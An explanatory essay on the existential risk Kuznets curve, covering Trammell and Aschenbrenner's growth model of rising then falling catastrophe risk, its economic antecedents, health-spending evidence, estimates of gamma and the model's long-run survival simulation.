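# The existential risk Kuznets curve and whether safety spending rises with wealth

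## What is the existential risk Kuznets curve?

The existential risk Kuznets curve is the hypothesis that the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe first rises and then falls as a society grows richer. Plotted against time, the risk looks like a hill. It rises at first because technologies such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens give a civilisation new ways to destroy itself. Later, people who already consume a great deal are willing to give up more for safety, so the risk falls. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) summarise the reason for the fall as "Safety is a luxury." In economics, a luxury is something on which people spend a larger share of their income as they get richer.

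Their illustration of the curve starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The yearly chance of catastrophe rises with technology to about 0.1 per cent today, peaks around the middle of this century, and then declines towards zero over the following few hundred years. They chose some of the numbers to make the picture clear, so the date of the peak is not a forecast. The model is meant to explain why the risk stops rising and starts to fall. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this change as a "pivot to safety", in which a wealthy society accepts slower growth for better odds of survival. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the change happens unless something, such as a lack of coordination, prevents it.

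### Hazard and survival

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. A war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would not qualify. A war that permanently returned humanity to the Stone Age is a borderline case. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019), the first draft of the model, counts it because the loss would be close to total. These models cover only risks that humans create. Natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are very small by comparison. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the annual chance of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000.

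The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time. It can exceed one, so it is not itself a probability. The probability of survival is e to the power of minus the cumulative risk, and the same formula works for a limited period. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year. The hazards add up to 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11 per cent. It is slightly less than 12 per cent because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if none happened in the earlier ones.

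A constant hazard of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 1 over 1,000 years, which leaves a 37 per cent chance of survival. Over 10,000 years it adds up to 10, and the chance falls to about one in 22,000. Any constant hazard, however small, eventually brings the chance of survival close to zero. If the hazard instead starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every century, it adds up to only 0.144 over all future time, and humanity has an 87 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

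Survival requires the hazard to fall fast enough that its sum over time stays finite. If the hazard drops to half its starting level after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on, it approaches zero, but so slowly that the sum grows without limit.

| Hazard rate, starting at 0.1% a year | Survival for 1,000 years | Survival for 1 million years | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
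| Constant | 37% | practically zero | zero |
| Halves every century | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Half after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, ... | 79% | 40% | zero |

Survival is possible only if the cumulative risk is finite. The downhill side of the curve therefore has to be steep enough, and a good deal of the theory is about what makes it so. ("For ever" is a mathematician's phrase here. Aschenbrenner means by it that humanity does not destroy itself, and leaves the natural limits on its future aside.)

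### The planner and the safety share

In the model, a planner decides how much to spend on safety. The planner is an imagined decision maker who chooses for the whole society to maximise expected discounted wellbeing. "Expected" means that the planner weighs wellbeing at each future date by the chance that civilisation still exists then. "Discounted" means that later wellbeing counts for less. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, wellbeing a century from now has about 14 per cent of the weight of wellbeing today. The planner is therefore rather impatient, but according to Aschenbrenner's draft, "no particular concern for the future is necessary" for rising wealth to shift resources towards safety.

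The existential risk Kuznets curve depends on the marginal utility of consumption, the extra wellbeing that one more unit of consumption brings. Marginal utility shrinks as consumption grows. A second coat, for example, is worth less to its owner than the first. The models describe how fast it shrinks with a single number, γ (gamma), by setting marginal utility equal to consumption to the power of minus γ. If γ is 1, doubling consumption halves the value of the next unit. If γ is 2, the same doubling cuts it to a quarter, and if γ is 0.5, only to about 71 per cent. The higher γ is, the less a rich society minds giving up some consumption to stay alive. Economists call this greater willingness to pay for safety the wealth effect. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1.

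The safety share is the fraction of some total that goes to safety. Authors use different totals, so the total must be named. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mean the fraction of potential consumption that a society forgoes for safety, whether by paying for pandemic detection or by banning a dangerous production method. Aschenbrenner's earlier draft uses the fraction of workers and the fraction of scientists who work on safety. Gan models an AI developer and uses the fraction of its computing power, assuming that the developer gives 5 per cent to safety research when no regulation applies. A company could devote 5 per cent of its computing power to safety but a different fraction of its staff or budget.

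The numerator is also hard to measure. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably a great underestimate for their purposes. It leaves out work against smaller disasters, much of which also protects against the largest ones, and the consumption that people lose to regulation. They are right, but this makes the share in their model much harder to measure than a line in a budget. As that share rises in the model, consumption keeps growing, though more slowly than it could.

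### Where the name comes from

The curve is named after Simon Kuznets, who was writing about inequality. In *Economic Growth and Income Inequality*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Kuznets (1955) proposed a "long swing" in which the gap between rich and poor widens in the early phases of industrialisation, steadies for a while, and then narrows. He had figures showing the narrowing in the United States, where the share of income going to the top fifth of families fell from 55 per cent in 1929 to 44 per cent in the years after the Second World War. He mostly inferred the widening from the movement of people out of the countryside, where incomes were low but fairly equal, into cities, where they were higher and less equal. He thought poorer city dwellers gained ground only later, partly through political power and protective legislation. He described the paper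 as "perhaps 5 per cent empirical information and 95 per cent speculation".

In the early 1990s, economists applied the inverted U to pollution. Critics of the North American Free Trade Agreement had warned that growth would damage Mexico's environment. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger responded in 1991 by comparing pollution levels and incomes in cities around the world, and found that several pollutants peaked at roughly the income Mexico had then reached. The World Bank's *World Development Report* of 1992 popularised the idea, which economists came to call the environmental Kuznets curve. Economists still dispute how well it fits the data. Stern (2004) observes that most models of growth and pollution can produce the inverted U, but only under certain assumptions and parameter values.

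The existential risk version descends directly from one of those models. Stokey (1998), in *Are There Limits to Growth?*, showed how pollution could rise and then fall with income, provided that marginal utility falls fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner kept the form of her pollution equation almost unchanged but replaced pollution with the hazard rate. They also acknowledge a debt to Brock and Taylor's survey of the field, a 2005 handbook chapter. In the working-paper version, *Economic Growth and the Environment* (2004), Brock and Taylor point out that in Stokey's analysis the share of potential output spent on fighting pollution climbs towards 100 per cent in the very long run, which they consider out of line with the actual costs of pollution control. They also build a model in which pollution rises and then falls while the share spent on abatement stays constant, because abatement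 technology keeps improving. A rise and fall in pollution therefore does not prove that growing wealth made people more willing to pay to reduce it.

Existential catastrophe differs from pollution in one important respect. In Stokey's model, pollution reduces wellbeing, but a country that gets past the peak can enjoy cleaner air. An existential catastrophe is irreversible, so a society reaches the falling part of the curve only if it survives the whole of the rising part. Its chance of survival therefore depends on cumulative risk, not just on the height of the peak. The evidence is also the reverse of what Kuznets had. He could document the fall in inequality but had to conjecture the earlier rise, whereas people cite nuclear weapons and biotechnology as signs that existential risk has risen, and nobody has yet observed it fall.

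### The time of perils

Other writers suggested that humanity might be passing through an unusually dangerous stage long before economists modelled the idea. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this stage the "time of perils" in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). The philosopher Derek Parfit explained how much depends on humanity surviving such a period, and Ord made the case again in *The Precipice* (2020). The usual view is that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next stretch of its history.

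If the hazard rate is high today and stays there, catastrophe is a matter of time. Anyone who believes the rate is high now but still hopes for a long future must therefore believe that it will fall a long way, which explains the appeal of the time of perils hypothesis. Hoping for a fall is not a reason to expect one, especially if technology has so far increased the danger. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that advocates of the hypothesis mostly assert it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that it lacked a strong defence, and they offer the Kuznets curve as an economic reason to take it seriously. They argue that the growth that produces the danger also eventually makes society willing to pay to remove it.

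According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's early version the best argument for the time of perils, but still rejects it. He objects that it makes consumption the source of danger, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technological growth. Without the link to consumption, he sees no strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

### How the model developed

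Aschenbrenner wrote the first draft of *Existential risk and growth* in the summer of 2019, as a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its model has two sectors, one producing consumption and the other safety, with scientists inventing new technologies for each. The hazard rises with total consumption and falls with total safety spending. Whether risk rises and then falls depends on how the hazard changes when consumption and safety spending grow in proportion. If the hazard falls, risk can fade without any special concern for safety. If it rises moderately, the inverted U can appear. If it rises very strongly while research yields less and less, catastrophe may be unavoidable. The working paper kept this argument (Aschenbrenner, 2020).

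The 2024 paper, with Trammell as first author, rebuilt the model without the two research sectors. Technology now advances at a given pace, the hazard depends on the level of technology and on policy, and the planner decides how much potential consumption to sacrifice. The authors believe this version withstands Thorstad's criticism. They also added a treatment of risks from developing a technology, as distinct from having it.

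Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) released a revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* on 23 December 2025. In its abstract, they present the Kuznets curve as one of two ways in which technological progress can indirectly lower risk. The other is by speeding up technological solutions. In the 2024 abstract, they had written that faster development typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or the speed itself is dangerous. They now write that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This claim is more guarded, since it allows that growth can also be too fast.

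All these versions of the curve describe what a well-informed planner would choose. What societies do differs from this, and what companies do differs even more. Gan's model already has an AI developer dividing its computing power between safety and everything else, but no planner runs such a firm. The first question is whether the model holds, given what economists know about γ and about how richer societies have treated health, accidents and pollution. The second is whether AI developers give a larger share of their resources to safety as their revenues and valuations grow, as the model predicts.

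## Why would richer people give up a larger share of income for safety?

If a household earns twice as much as its neighbour and spends twice as much on smoke alarms, safer cars and doctors, it spends the same share of its income on safety. The share rises only if the value people put on staying alive grows faster than their consumption. Whether that happens depends mainly on γ.

### The value of a year of life

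Let u(c) be the wellbeing that a person gets from a year with consumption c. If marginal utility is c to the power of minus γ, a suitable formula is

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

which becomes the natural logarithm of c when γ is 1. The "minus 1" fixes the zero. At c = 1 life is just worth living: a year of it is no better and no worse than being dead. Someone with c = 4 consumes four times as much as that.

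A person who loses a year of life loses u(c). Dividing by marginal utility, u′(c), converts this loss into units of consumption. Dividing again by c gives the value of a life-year as a multiple of a year's consumption:

u(c) / (u′(c)c) = (c^(γ−1) − 1) / (γ − 1).

When γ is 1, this is again the logarithm of c.

| γ | c = 2 | c = 4 | c = 10 | As c grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.37 | approaches 2 |
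| 1 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.30 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 4.32 | no limit |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | no limit |

With γ at 2, raising consumption from 2 to 10 raises the wellbeing of a year only from 0.5 to 0.9, while marginal utility drops from 0.25 to 0.01. Life becomes somewhat better, but the ratio rises mostly because consumption becomes far easier to give up. With γ at 0.5, the ratio also rises at first but never passes 2, so beyond a certain point richer people pay more for safety only in proportion to their consumption.

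Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same formula with γ at 1.5. They assume that a life-year is now worth about four times a year's consumption, slightly less than an estimate of five for the United States in 2019. Under the formula, this assumption implies that people today consume about nine times the level at which life is just worth living.

To remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing the year, a person would give up a share of consumption equal to roughly a thousandth of the ratio. With γ at 2, that share is 0.1 per cent at c = 2 and 0.9 per cent at c = 10.

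The argument works because death takes away all of u(c). But Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that to avoid a proportional loss, such as a slump that cuts everyone's consumption by a tenth, people would sacrifice the same fraction of their consumption however much they consume. The argument therefore applies to existential catastrophes, but not to every disaster that would make people poorer.

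### What the money buys

The share of income spent on safety also depends on how much safety the money buys. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) worked out how this combines with the value of life. They wanted to know whether the growth of American health spending was a reasonable response to rising incomes. Their intuition was that as people get older and richer, they gain less from "a third car, yet another television, more clothing" than from another year of life.

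In their simplest model, a person divides a fixed income between consumption, c, and health spending, h. Health spending buys life expectancy, and lifetime wellbeing is life expectancy multiplied by u(c). A planner chooses the split that makes this product largest. At the best split, the last dollar of health spending raises life expectancy by the same percentage as the last dollar of consumption raises yearly wellbeing. Rearranging that condition gives

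h/c = (elasticity of life expectancy) × u(c) / (u′(c)c).

The elasticity is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by one per cent. The other term is the ratio in the table.

Suppose the elasticity stays at 0.1. With γ at 2, the best health share of income is 9 per cent at c = 2, 23 per cent at c = 4 and 47 per cent at c = 10. With γ at 0.5, the shares are 6, 9 and 12 per cent, and the share never exceeds 17 per cent, however rich people become.

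The elasticity may fall, though, because once everyone has the cheap and effective treatments, another one per cent of spending may add less. With γ = 2, the value ratio triples between c = 4 and c = 10, so the best health share would shrink if the elasticity fell by more than two thirds over that range. Hall and Jones describe this as a race between diminishing returns in consumption and in health. In their extreme case, medicine cannot keep anyone alive past 100, and health spending would stop rising once that limit was reached, however rich people became.

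### Health spending in the United States

To see which effect is stronger, Hall and Jones built a fuller model in which incomes grow and each of 20 age groups has its own death rate and health spending. The planner in the model gives equal weight to everyone alive. They fitted the model to American data from 1950 to 2000.

They first had to estimate how well health spending works. They acknowledge that the literature has reached no real consensus on how much of the fall in mortality is due to medicine. Excluding accidents and homicides, they assumed that better technology and a larger share of resources for health together explained two thirds of the fall. They attributed the remaining third to causes such as better education, less smoking and cleaner air. They measure health as the inverse of the death rate, and estimate that one per cent more health spending improves it by 0.25 to 0.40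 per cent for young children and the middle-aged, but by only 0.04 per cent for the oldest group. Saving one more life among people in their early forties cost about $160,000 in 1950 and $1.9 million in 2000, both in 2000 dollars.

Hall and Jones set γ to 2 and also tried values from 1.01 to 2.5. They set the zero of wellbeing to match the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Paying $3,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of death implies a value of $3 million, the figure they used for people in their late thirties. Published estimates ranged from about $2 million to $9 million.

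The share of US resources (private consumption plus government purchases) going to health rose from 5.2 per cent in 1950 to 9.4 per cent in 1975 and 15.4 per cent in 2000. In the model, the best share for 2050 is between 23 and 45 per cent, depending on the assumptions, and in most runs it exceeds 30 per cent. The value of γ mainly determines how steeply the share rises. When γ is 1.01, the share falls over time because the returns to health spending shrink faster than the value of life grows. The value of a statistical life mainly determines the level of the share. If it is $5 million instead of $3 million, the best share for 2000 is 28 per cent, almost twice the actual share.

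Many health economists attribute the rise in health spending to new and expensive treatments. Hall and Jones accept that these played a part, but reply that people choose whether to use a treatment and that someone had a reason to invent it. They also note that the health share rose in nearly every advanced country, although those countries pay for health care in very different ways. They concede that differences in income between individual Americans have little effect on health spending, and suggest that insurance may hide the effect.

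Since 2007 the share has risen more slowly than their projection would require. Health spending was 18.0 per cent of GDP in 2024, according to the *NHE Fact Sheet* of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the largest public insurance programmes. The American Medical Association describes this as similar to the shares of the past decade, apart from a jump to 19.7 per cent in 2020, during the pandemic. The agency's latest projections, which Rakshit, Telesford and colleagues (2026) summarise in *How much is health spending expected to grow?*, are 18.7 per cent for 2026 and 20.6 per cent for 2034. To reach 30 per cent by 2050, the share would then have to grow by 0.6 percentage points a year, more than twice the pace projected for 2024 to 2034. (GDP includes investment, so the current share would be somewhat higher on Hall and Jones's own measure. The gap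 would remain.)

This does not refute the model, which describes what a planner ought to spend. Hall and Jones could reply that Americans now spend too little on health. But if a rising share supports the model and a flat one only shows that people are making a mistake, health spending is weak evidence about whether the model is right. If the wealth effect were strong, one would expect the health share to rise over a decade of income growth, yet it hardly moved.

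### Choosing what to invent

Hall and Jones took income growth as given. In *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2016), society chooses what to invent as well as what to buy. The paper opens with a simple "Russian roulette" model, in which a new idea occasionally causes a disaster, but its main model has two kinds of technology.

One sector makes ordinary consumption goods, and the other makes things that keep people alive, such as medicines, airbags, pollution scrubbers and lifeguard services. Researchers and workers can work in either sector. Jones gave both sectors the same production and research technology, so neither has a built-in advantage. The death rate is h to the power of minus β, where h is now the quantity of life-saving goods per person. If β is 0.25, doubling h cuts the death rate by about 16 per cent. The planner maximises the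 expected lifetime wellbeing of a person who doesn't care about later generations.

The best allocation of workers follows a simple rule:

(workers in the life-saving sector) / (workers in the consumption sector) = β × death rate × value of a life relative to consumption.

As a society grows richer, its death rate falls, so there are fewer deaths left to prevent. But if γ is above 1, each life also becomes more valuable relative to consumption. The first effect depends on β and the second on γ − 1, so the share of income spent on safety rises if γ − 1 is larger than β.

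If γ is greater than 1 + β, the value of life dominates. Workers and researchers keep moving into the life-saving sector, and the fraction left in the consumption sector shrinks towards zero. Consumption still grows, because the population of researchers grows and good ideas accumulate. But with γ set to 1.5 or 2 and β to 0.10 or 0.25, Jones finds that its long-run growth is only between 33 and 79 per cent of the feasible rate, with an average of 56 per cent. GDP growth does not slow in the long run, because GDP includes life-saving goods. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, rightly concludes that growth in this model is not bad, but is less valuable than safety and competes with it for researchers.

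If γ is less than 1 + β, the death rate instead falls faster than the value of life rises, and people and ideas shift towards consumption. A society can therefore become very safe while devoting a shrinking share of its effort to safety.

From 1960 to 2007, American death rates fell by 1.2 per cent a year while real health spending rose by 4.1 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a rough estimate for β of 0.29. This is probably too high, because it attributes the whole fall in mortality to health spending. Hall and Jones had earlier found values between 0.10 and 0.25 for adults up to the age of 80. With these values of β, γ has to be above about 1.1 to 1.3 for the share of income spent on safety to rise.

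Jones also simulates the path from the present, though only as an illustration. Consumption growth falls from 1.6 per cent a year now to 1.3 per cent in the long run, although 3.2 per cent would be feasible. To match his targets, which include a life-year worth 3.5 times a year's consumption, he needs γ to be 2.7 and β to be 0.6. This β is twice his own rough estimate from the mortality data.

### How large is γ?

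Economists infer γ mostly from choices unrelated to death, such as how people save, how much extra return they demand for holding risky assets, and how much they work when their wages change. Hall and Jones think this evidence suggests a value of about 2. Jones considers values above 1 reasonable given the evidence from asset prices and labour supply, and reports that values above 1.5 are common.

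The evidence from saving is less settled. If γ is high, people want steady consumption and will not shift much of it between years to earn a higher return. Hall (1988) concluded that people are reluctant to do so, and several careful studies of individual behaviour agree. But Jones also cites Vissing-Jorgensen and Attanasio (2003) and Gruber (2006), who found people willing enough to shift consumption to suggest that γ is below 1. If γ is below 1, the ratio in the table levels off, and in Jones's model resources move away from safety.

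Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat 1.5 as a central estimate and acknowledge that they focus on values above 1 partly because those values produce the important results. This focus is defensible, since most of the estimates they and Jones cite are above 1. But 1.5 is not far above the thresholds, which lie between 1 and 1.3, well within the range over which economists disagree.

The models use the same γ to describe how willing savers are to accept uneven consumption and how much more people will pay to stay alive as they get richer, though one number may not fit both. Studies of how the value of a statistical life changes with income give more direct evidence on the second, but their results also differ. Some imply a γ of about 2, and others imply a much weaker response.

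### Where is the zero?

Adding a constant to everyone's wellbeing matters here because people are comparing being alive with being dead. In most of economics, they only compare one bundle of goods with another, so the constant changes nothing. Hall and Jones credit this observation to Sherwin Rosen (1988). Many earlier studies left the constant out and therefore had to keep γ below 1. With γ above 1 and no constant, the formula makes wellbeing negative at every level of consumption, which would imply that everyone would be better off dead.

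The result requires the economist to choose a zero for the utility scale, but people's behaviour limits that choice. People reveal what they would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, and the economist picks the zero that fits. If γ is above 1, the value of a life-year rises faster than consumption wherever the zero is set, as long as life is worth living at some level of consumption.

If γ is below 1, the zero matters a great deal. With γ at 0.5 and the zero at c = 1, a life-year can never be worth more than two years' consumption, yet it has been estimated at 3.5 to 5. The formula can match those estimates only with a constant so large that life would be worth living with no consumption at all. The ratio of a life-year's value to a year's consumption then falls towards 2 as people get richer, instead of rising towards it. A low γ, fitted to what people actually pay, therefore implies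 that richer people would give up a smaller share of their income for safety.

High values of γ imply that life stops being worth living at an oddly high level of consumption. Jones remarks that this level is so low that one can ignore it, but with γ at 2, his figures for the United States (a life-year worth $125,000 and consumption of $36,000 per person) put it at about $8,000 a year. Many people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. With γ at 1, the level would be about $1,100, which is easier to believe, but the wealth effect would be much weaker.

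The formula arguably only has to describe people who are already well off, since their choices are the ones that will matter as the world grows richer. But it has a strong implication for them too. With γ at 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and on Jones's figures an American has already reached almost 80 per cent of it, so no invention could make a year of that American's life more than about 30 per cent better than it is now. If future goods can improve life by more than that, marginal utility will fall more slowly than a γ of 2 implies, and people's reluctance to take risks for growth will rise more slowly too.

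## How does the growth model make risk rise and then fall?

When γ is above 1, people become more willing to give up consumption for survival as they get richer. That alone would make a society steadily safer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises at first because technology, which increases what people can consume, also gives them more ways to destroy themselves. The planner chooses only how much consumption to give up to lower the hazard.

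### Technology, consumption and the hazard

Technology, A, is the most that a society could consume if it did nothing for safety. It grows at a constant rate g, which the planner cannot change. The planner picks a number x between 0 and 1, and society consumes

C = Ax.

Society consumes a share x of its potential consumption and gives up the rest, 1 − x, for safety. This second share is the safety share, so if x is 0.9, society gives up a tenth of its potential consumption. The model treats safety spending and bans the same way.

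The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of the hazard. A one per cent rise in technology raises the hazard by about α per cent if x stays the same, and a one per cent fall in x lowers it by about β per cent if technology stays the same.

The condition α > 0 means that new technology makes the world more dangerous unless people give up more for safety. Anyone who believes that technology has raised existential risk, and would keep raising it under unchanged policy, has to accept a similar condition. The condition also makes survival harder to explain, since the hazard never falls by itself.

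The condition β > α means that safety can outrun technology. Replacing x with C/A gives

δ = δ̄ C^β / A^(β−α).

If a society froze its consumption (C) and put all further growth into safety, the hazard would fall as A rose. With α at 1, β at 2 and growth of 2 per cent a year, the hazard would fall by 2 per cent a year. If β were no larger than α, even a permanent freeze would not reduce the hazard. Reducing it would require consumption to fall to nothing, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "the destruction of civilization by other means".

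When β > 1, safety spending has diminishing returns. With β at 2, giving up the first tenth of potential consumption removes 19 per cent of the original hazard, while giving up the last tenth removes only 1 per cent.

### When the planner starts to give something up

The planner maximises expected discounted wellbeing. Yearly wellbeing is u(c), as given earlier, which is zero at a consumption of 1. The value of civilisation, v, is the expected discounted wellbeing of the whole future, given that humanity has survived so far. A catastrophe destroys v, so the expected loss per year is δv.

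Suppose the planner considers giving up one per cent of consumption. Marginal utility is C^(−γ), so the sacrifice costs one per cent of C^(1−γ). In return, the hazard falls by β per cent, which saves β per cent of δv. The sacrifice is worth making if

βδv > C^(1−γ).

Before anyone has given up anything, x is 1 and consumption equals A. The condition is then

βδ̄A^α v > A^(1−γ).

In a poor society with weak technology, the left side is small. There is little danger to remove, and the future is worth less because people will be poor for a long time. The right side is large when γ is above 1, because a proportional cut in consumption hurts poor people more. As technology advances, the hazard grows and so does v, since a society that starts richer can consume more at the same level of safety. Meanwhile, the same proportional cut in consumption hurts less. The two sides become equal on one date,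 t*.

Before t*, the planner gives up no consumption to reduce the small danger. The first sacrifice would have only a limited effect and later ones would be even less worthwhile, so if the first is not worth making, none is. The planner therefore keeps x at 1, knowing that risk will rise. Consumption grows as fast as technology and the hazard grows α times as fast as technology, which produces the rising part of the curve.

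### What happens after t*

After t*, the planner keeps the cost and benefit of a further sacrifice equal:

βδv = C^(1−γ).

When γ is above 1, yearly wellbeing has a ceiling of 1/(γ − 1), so the value of civilisation, v, has a ceiling of that number divided by the discount rate. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 2 per cent, the ceilings are 2 for yearly wellbeing and 100 for v. Once v is close to its ceiling and nearly constant, the equation implies that the hazard must shrink in proportion to C^(1−γ). If consumption grows by one per cent, the hazard falls by γ − 1 per cent.

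The hazard formula supplies the other half of the answer. It makes the hazard grow at β times the growth rate of consumption, minus (β − α)g. Both statements can hold only if, in the long run,

- consumption grows at g(β − α)/(β + γ − 1),
- x falls at g(α + γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1),
- the hazard falls at g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1).

The planner splits the gains from technology between consumption, which keeps growing, and safety. A higher γ shifts the split towards safety because the value of extra consumption falls faster as consumption grows.

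### Why survival requires γ above 1

A hazard that falls by a fixed percentage every year adds up to a finite sum, so humanity has a positive chance of surviving forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that this happens on the planner's path if and only if γ is above 1. The table shows the long-run results for three values of γ, with α at 1, β at 2, and growth and the discount rate both at 2 per cent.

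| | γ = 1.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | falls 1.2% a year | falls 1% a year | falls 1% a year |
| Consumption | grows 0.8% a year | grows 1% a year | grows 1% a year |
| Hazard | falls 0.4% a year | approaches 1/t after t years | settles at 0.5% a year |
| Chance of surviving for ever | positive | zero | zero |

With γ at 0.5, wellbeing has no ceiling. As consumption grows, the future becomes more valuable, but the benefit of a proportional rise in consumption grows just as fast. The planner therefore has no reason to keep lowering the hazard, which settles at 0.5 per cent a year. That is about five times today's simulated hazard, and once the hazard reached that level, humanity would survive another 200 years on average. The choice is rational for a planner who discounts the future, because each year of life is so much better than the last that the permanent risk seems worthwhile.

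When γ is exactly 1, consumption grows exponentially but the value of civilisation grows only linearly. The hazard falls towards zero in proportion to 1/t. In the long run, survival to a date ten times as far away is about a tenth as likely, and the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

Prospects for survival are still poor when γ is just above 1, although the bottom row makes 1 look like a sharp threshold. With γ at 1.1, the hazard falls by less than 0.1 per cent a year and takes about 730 years to halve. The chance of survival depends heavily on whether γ is 1.1 or 1.5, and the estimates do not show which is right.

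In all three columns x approaches zero, so the safety share approaches 100 per cent. A rising safety share therefore does not prove that a society is on the safe side of the threshold. When γ is 0.5, all the extra effort goes into cancelling the dangers of new technology.

The discount rate has no effect on the threshold, so a lower rate brings safety forward but cannot make up for a γ below 1. If the planner discounts at 1 per cent instead of 2, the ceiling on v doubles. With γ at 1.5, the hazard is then about 43 per cent lower at any distant date, but it still falls at the same 0.4 per cent a year.

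### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the case in the first column. Their simulation starts in 1949, so the present, 2024, is year 75. They take γ, growth and the discount rate from the macroeconomic literature, and set the starting level of technology to match the value of a life-year today. Solving their equations with these values gives roughly the following path.

| Year | Potential consumption (2024 = 1) | Safety share | Actual consumption (2024 = 1) | Hazard per year |
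|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02% |
| 2024 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.11% |
| 2049 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 2149 | 12 | 71% | 3.5 | 0.11% |
| 2349 | 665 | over 97% | 17 | 0.05% |

In 2024, the planner gives up nothing, because the safety gained from a one per cent sacrifice would be worth a little under half of the loss. The benefit grows by about 2 per cent a year as the hazard rises, while the loss shrinks by 1 per cent a year, so the two become equal about 25 years later. The planner then cuts x quickly, and the hazard immediately starts to fall, but slowly, halving about every 170 years.

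In this simulation, the chance of surviving for ever from 2024 on is about 65 per cent. Most of the 35 per cent chance of existential catastrophe comes after risk peaks in 2049, because risk then takes so long to fall. The cumulative risk from 2024 is 0.43, of which only about 0.035 arises before the peak, about 0.14 in the century after it, and the remaining 0.25 later.

The slow decline in risk also means that the "time of perils" lasts longer than the name suggests. In 2149, after a century in which the planner's sacrifices have grown to 71 per cent of potential consumption, the hazard is only back to today's level. The risk per century doesn't fall to 1 per cent until around 2700. These dates matter little, because the decline could be much faster with other parameter values, but risk on a Kuznets curve can fall very slowly and still allow survival.

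### The years of zero sacrifice

In the basic model, the hazard rises only while the safety share is zero and starts to fall as soon as that share becomes positive. In reality, people already make some effort to prevent existential catastrophes, and they began while the danger was, by most accounts, still growing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this feature of the model "potentially unappealing" and trace it to Stokey's pollution model, which has the same abrupt switch from rising to falling.

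The corner comes from the shape of the hazard function near x = 1, and they remove it by changing that shape. In an appendix, they multiply the hazard by

(1 − (1 − x)^0.6) / x.

This factor equals 1 when x is 1 and drops steeply as soon as x falls below 1. Giving up 0.1 per cent of consumption lowers the hazard by 1.7 per cent under the new function, compared with 0.2 per cent under the original function with β at 2. The reduction in hazard per unit of consumption given up grows without limit as the sacrifice approaches zero, so the planner always gives up at least a tiny amount as long as civilisation is worth preserving. Safety spending then starts small and grows smoothly, while the hazard rises, levels off and falls.

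When x is close to zero, the factor settles at 0.6, which changes the level of the hazard there but not the long-run growth rates. The survival result therefore does not depend on the zero phase. However, the rise and fall in the hazard requires a particular shape of curve near x = 1. With a different curve there, according to the paper, the planner might make large sacrifices from the outset, or early sacrifices might work so well that the hazard fell from the beginning.

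The model is thus consistent with zero or near-zero spending today. Ord's figure of $100 million a year is about 0.00014 per cent of world consumption, and even a total a thousand times larger would be a very small share. This fit is only weak support for the model, however, because an observer cannot tell from the spending alone whether a society is wise or foolish to spend nothing.

They differ in how much a small sacrifice would achieve. When defending the assumption of diminishing returns, the authors use an estimate from Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2024), who think that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the probability of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 per cent. That would cut the risk by about 5.4 per cent for 0.064 per cent of the decade's consumption, which implies a β of at least 87 for the first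 sacrifices.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this number only to show that returns must diminish, since buying safety at that rate indefinitely would push the risk below zero. But the simulation sets β to 2. If the true figure near x = 1 were close to 87, a small sacrifice in 2024 would be worth about twenty times its cost, and the planner would have started spending on safety long ago. On that estimate, the world's low spending is a policy failure, and the hazard is rising for a different reason from the one in the model. The estimate is weak evidence because it rests on guesses about the size of the risk and what the money would achieve, but it is the only evidence on β in the paper, and it counts against the idea that humanity is rationally waiting for t*.

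### A safety share of 100 per cent

Late in the path, the planner gives up nearly all potential consumption for safety, but by then potential consumption is enormous. In the simulated year 2349, people give up more than 97 per cent of it and still consume 17 times as much as today. Much of this sacrifice might consist of not making dangerous products. National accounts would not record that, so the measured share of output spent on safety could be far lower.

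Brock and Taylor's criticism of the abatement share in Stokey's model therefore applies here too, because α > 0. Under that condition, each advance in technology adds danger at a given x, so the hazard can fall only if the sacrifice keeps growing.

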